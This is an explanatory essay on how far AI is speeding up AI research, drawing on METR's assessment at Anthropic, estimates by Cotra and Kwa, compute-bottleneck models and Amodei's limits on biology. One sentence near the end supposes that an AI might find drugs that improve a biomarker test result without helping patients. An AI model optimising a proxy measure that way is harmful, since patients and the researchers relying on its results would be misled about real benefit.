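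In a year, a laboratory could run 8,760 one-hour experiments in sequence, but only four of its largest pretraining runs if each takes three months. Researchers can't rely on small experiments alone, because some ideas help a small model but do little for a large one. Every experiment also uses chips that another experiment could have used. If AI systems take over the thinking, computing time is likely to be the slow part of AI research.

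### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI already speeds up this work is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks on the study. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of pretraining, reinforcement learning and computing use, and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees.

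On METR's main measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. The 1.4 figure may mean that the index had scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, though it would not be surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

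METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the 80% figure is taken literally, AI accounted for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so without AI's help Anthropic would have been progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. Staff said AI mostly assisted human researchers and made few important contributions entirely on its own.

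In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026), METR considered this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

The team also looked for anything that might stop progress over the following 12 months, such as a shortage of algorithmic ideas, data, or computing for training and experiments. They saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck, but they were not confident about this because their picture had changed several times as they received more detailed information.

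Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the details on bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing what drives the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

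The index also covers mainly tasks with clear answers, where search should be strongest, so the acceleration it shows is weak evidence about progress in judgement or taste. METR adds that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

The result is striking even with these doubts. Good ideas get harder to find, so a company normally needs more researchers and chips each year to keep progressing at the same rate. thezvi notes that the METR team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

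### From faster code to faster progress

Doubling a company's progress takes much more than doubling the speed of its researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. She works at METR but had no part in the study and didn't see the redacted evidence. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Capabilities grow through both better software and more training compute. If compute normally supplies a third of the growth and keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the total. If compute supplies half, software has to improve three times as fast.
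2. Software progress depends on both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing doesn't speed up, the labour has to increase by the square of the software speed-up. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts this at four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour.

She estimates a factor of roughly ten, which she compares to every researcher at Anthropic living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Her figure is close to the employees' estimate of 12, but both are too uncertain for the agreement to add much confidence.

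In July, Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, had reasoned in the other direction, starting from Anthropic's report that its staff were producing eight times as much code as before. If researchers had spent half their time coding, and each result still needed the same amount of code, even instant coding could at most double their results, and therefore their code. They must therefore have been writing more code for each result, perhaps by testing ideas they would once have skipped.

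In one of Kwa's scenarios, coding is at least 23 times faster, but other work has sped up much less, so researchers are 2.75 times as productive overall. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

By Cotra's method, his figure of 2.75 times the labour would make software improve about 1.7 times as fast (√2.75). If compute supplies a third of the growth, total progress would be about 1.4 times as fast, which is near the bottom of METR's range. Kwa was also describing the spring, before Anthropic had finished training its newest internal models, so both estimates could be roughly right for their dates.

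### Can better ideas replace chips?

If AI systems could do unlimited research but the number of chips stayed the same, progress would depend on how well thinking can stand in for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats a shortage of computing as one of the strongest objections to runaway progress, and examines it with a formula that economists use for two inputs. In a version that weights the inputs equally,

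Y = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, C is the computing used for experiments and L is the research labour, each scaled so that today's value is 1. The number ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, the second term approaches zero as labour grows without limit, so Y can't exceed 2^(−1/ρ). With ρ = −0.2 that ceiling is 2^5, or 32, and Forethought's note puts it at about 30, however capable the AI researchers are. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes Y = √(C × L), the version Cotra used, and the ceiling disappears.

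| Pace of software progress | Labour needed if ρ is zero | Labour needed if ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times today's | 6 times | 8 times |
| 10 times | 100 times | about 800 times |
| 30 times | 900 times | about 2.7 billion times |
| 40 times | 1,600 times | No amount is enough |

The two versions hardly differ at the pace METR measured, so the study's results don't show which is right, but they differ greatly once progress is at least ten times as fast as before.

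At the ceiling of 30, one year would bring thirty years of software progress, which might be enough to produce systems far beyond today's. A limit on the eventual pace therefore may not give much protection against rapid change.

Attempts to measure ρ haven't helped much. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used data from four leading laboratories and found that labour could readily replace computing under one model, but not under another that allowed for the growing size of the AI models researchers have to test.

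Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* makes the sceptical case more concretely. A company shouldn't run AI researchers whose ideas are no better than the best human's, because they use chips that could run experiments. Suppose a team has 100 ideas and chips to test ten, and one idea in ten works. With another 1,000 ideas of the same quality, the team would still get one success for every ten experiments. An AI that could tell in advance which ideas were promising might raise that to three or four, but never above ten. To go further, it would need better ideas or a way to learn more from smaller experiments.

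Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize, is among those who expect experiments and computing to limit progress. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, he also said models were "very far" from doing fairly simple software engineering on their own. That claim is now out of date, since even METR's lowest estimate has GPT-5.6 Sol completing 11-hour software tasks half the time. This doesn't weaken his argument about computing, which would apply even if models were perfect programmers.

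Even with enough AI researchers, there is also a limit to how many can be used productively. In Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, this limit depends on the ability to divide up a project, coordinate the work and combine the results. Technology such as Anthropic's teams of agents raises the limit. In the past such technology usually kept up with the growth in research staff, but it might not if the number of AI researchers rose a thousandfold in a year. Agents can try separate ideas at the same time, but a step that depends on earlier results has to wait for them, however many agents there are.

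### When acceleration feeds on itself

Optimists about software expect each improvement to help produce the next. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this feedback could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Whether it does depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles.

Suppose that each doubling of software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

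2^(1/r) / 2

Progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the one before, so a first doubling of 12 months is followed by doublings of 9.5 and 7.6 months. If r is 0.75, each takes 1.26 times as long, and the same 12 months is followed by 15 and 19.

The dispute over chips also matters here. In its later essay on data, Forethought suggests that software might progress half as fast if training compute stopped growing, which would halve r. In the example, that alone would turn acceleration into a slowdown.

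In the most dramatic extrapolation, Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, the naive reading is superintelligence within a year. One year of faster progress, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, is weak evidence for that. But it does make a rapid acceleration much more plausible than it seemed in 2025, especially since METR found no near-term obstacle.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* calls for direct tests. For example, a laboratory could give randomly chosen teams half their usual computing power for three months and measure how much less they discover. If those teams did almost as well by choosing their experiments more carefully, limited computing power would be a weaker objection to a software intelligence explosion.

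### Amodei on what intelligence can't hurry

For work outside the data centre, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, offers the most detailed forecast. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Then he asks what else would be in short supply:

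- *Speed of the outside world.* Cells, animals and machinery take time, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- *Data.* Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- *Complexity.* Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead.
- *People.* Laws, habits and the duty not to harm anyone rule out some shortcuts.
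- *Physics.* Nothing travels faster than light, and chips can hold only so many transistors.

He expects AI to work around many of these limits over time, for example by developing cell tests that replace slow animal experiments. He estimates that biology could make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in five to ten years. He is open to even more in that time, but very sceptical that anyone could get 100 years of progress in one year, because too many experiments would have to succeed the first time.

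The estimate rests on the view that a few discoveries, about one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology. Amodei thinks talent limits these discoveries, because the same researchers often make several and some came much later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, for about 25 years before anyone realised it could edit genes. He also thinks most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at the same time.

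CRISPR is a good example of an idea that could be found in existing knowledge. But such ideas are easy to recognise afterwards. Many others probably looked just as promising and failed in the laboratory, and an AI would have to test those too.

A tenfold speed-up is possible only if unavoidable waiting takes up less than a tenth of the time that progress takes now. Clinical trials are the obvious difficulty, but Amodei argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. Suppose the usual treatment cures half of patients. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, a trial needs about 40 patients in each group if the new drug cures 80%, but about 1,600 if it cures 55%. Regulators approved the COVID-19 vaccines in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough.

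He concludes that a very effective drug might take a year. Three attempts in a row would then fit comfortably into his five to ten years. The argument is convincing for infections and some cancers, where a good drug shows its effect quickly, but weaker for diseases that develop over decades. Amodei himself says that treatments for ageing need reliable *biomarkers*, measurements such as a blood test that show early whether a treatment is working. Such a measurement would act as a verifier and could shorten a 30-year trial to months. But researchers would first have to show that it predicts how long people live, and an AI might find drugs that improve the test result without helping the patient.

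### Which disputes depend on the route

Erdil, Cotra and Forethought mostly agree about the route but disagree about the pace of AI research. They all accept that AI research experiments run on computers. They differ over whether good ideas can replace chips, how quickly the ideas run out and how many AI researchers can usefully work at once. Someone certain that search is the best source of training signal could still take either side on these questions.

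The choice of route matters much more in medicine and farming. Unless people already know enough to compute the answers, even a superintelligence will advance these fields only as fast as trials and growing seasons allow.

Even if a model got instant feedback on checkable tasks, its improvement at them might not carry over to other work.

### What this means field by field

Mathematics has the fewest limits on how fast capabilities can rise, because Lean can check a proof without waiting for anything outside the computer and many problems are independent enough to attack at once. Computing costs limit the pace, but better training keeps lowering the cost of each proof. People may become the bottleneck, since mathematicians still have to understand the results and decide which questions matter, and AI could prove theorems much faster than anyone can read them.

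Capabilities in software should rise nearly as fast wherever tests capture what the customer wants. Learning from real users takes longer. Cursor's five-hour cycle for updating Composer allows at most about 1,750 rounds a year, while a one-second test can be run millions of times in a year. Some faults take a year to appear, and faster chips can't shorten that wait unless someone can reproduce the fault in a test.

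AI research will probably keep accelerating in the near term. METR saw no sign of a barrier within a year, and labour has already replaced enough computing to raise the pace considerably. Longer-term forecasts depend on ρ and r, which nobody has measured well. A tenfold acceleration is plausible, but the evidence doesn't justify confidence in either an explosion or an early halt.

Biology will speed up unevenly. AI can compare many candidates at once and remove the delays between experiments, so Amodei's tenfold gain is plausible for laboratory discoveries that require only cell experiments lasting a few days. Treatments whose benefits take years to show will lag behind discoveries, and one failed trial can delay a project by a year or more.

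Physical work lies in between. At the pace of Physical Intelligence's box-assembling robots, a round of practice and retraining would take a single robot about 360 hours, which allows about 24 rounds a year. A thousand robots could collect the same practice in minutes and share what they learned. But factories would first have to build them, and even with a thousand robots, nobody could quickly learn how their motors wear out over five years.

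Institutions are likely to change most slowly, partly because of choices people make. A school that changes how it teaches reading may need several years to see whether children read better. Governments can act quickly in an emergency, as they did with the COVID-19 vaccines, but Amodei lists nuclear power and even elevators among the useful technologies held back by regulation or misplaced fear. AI could draft a better law in seconds, but a legislature would still have to pass it, and people would have to live under it before anyone knew whether it worked.
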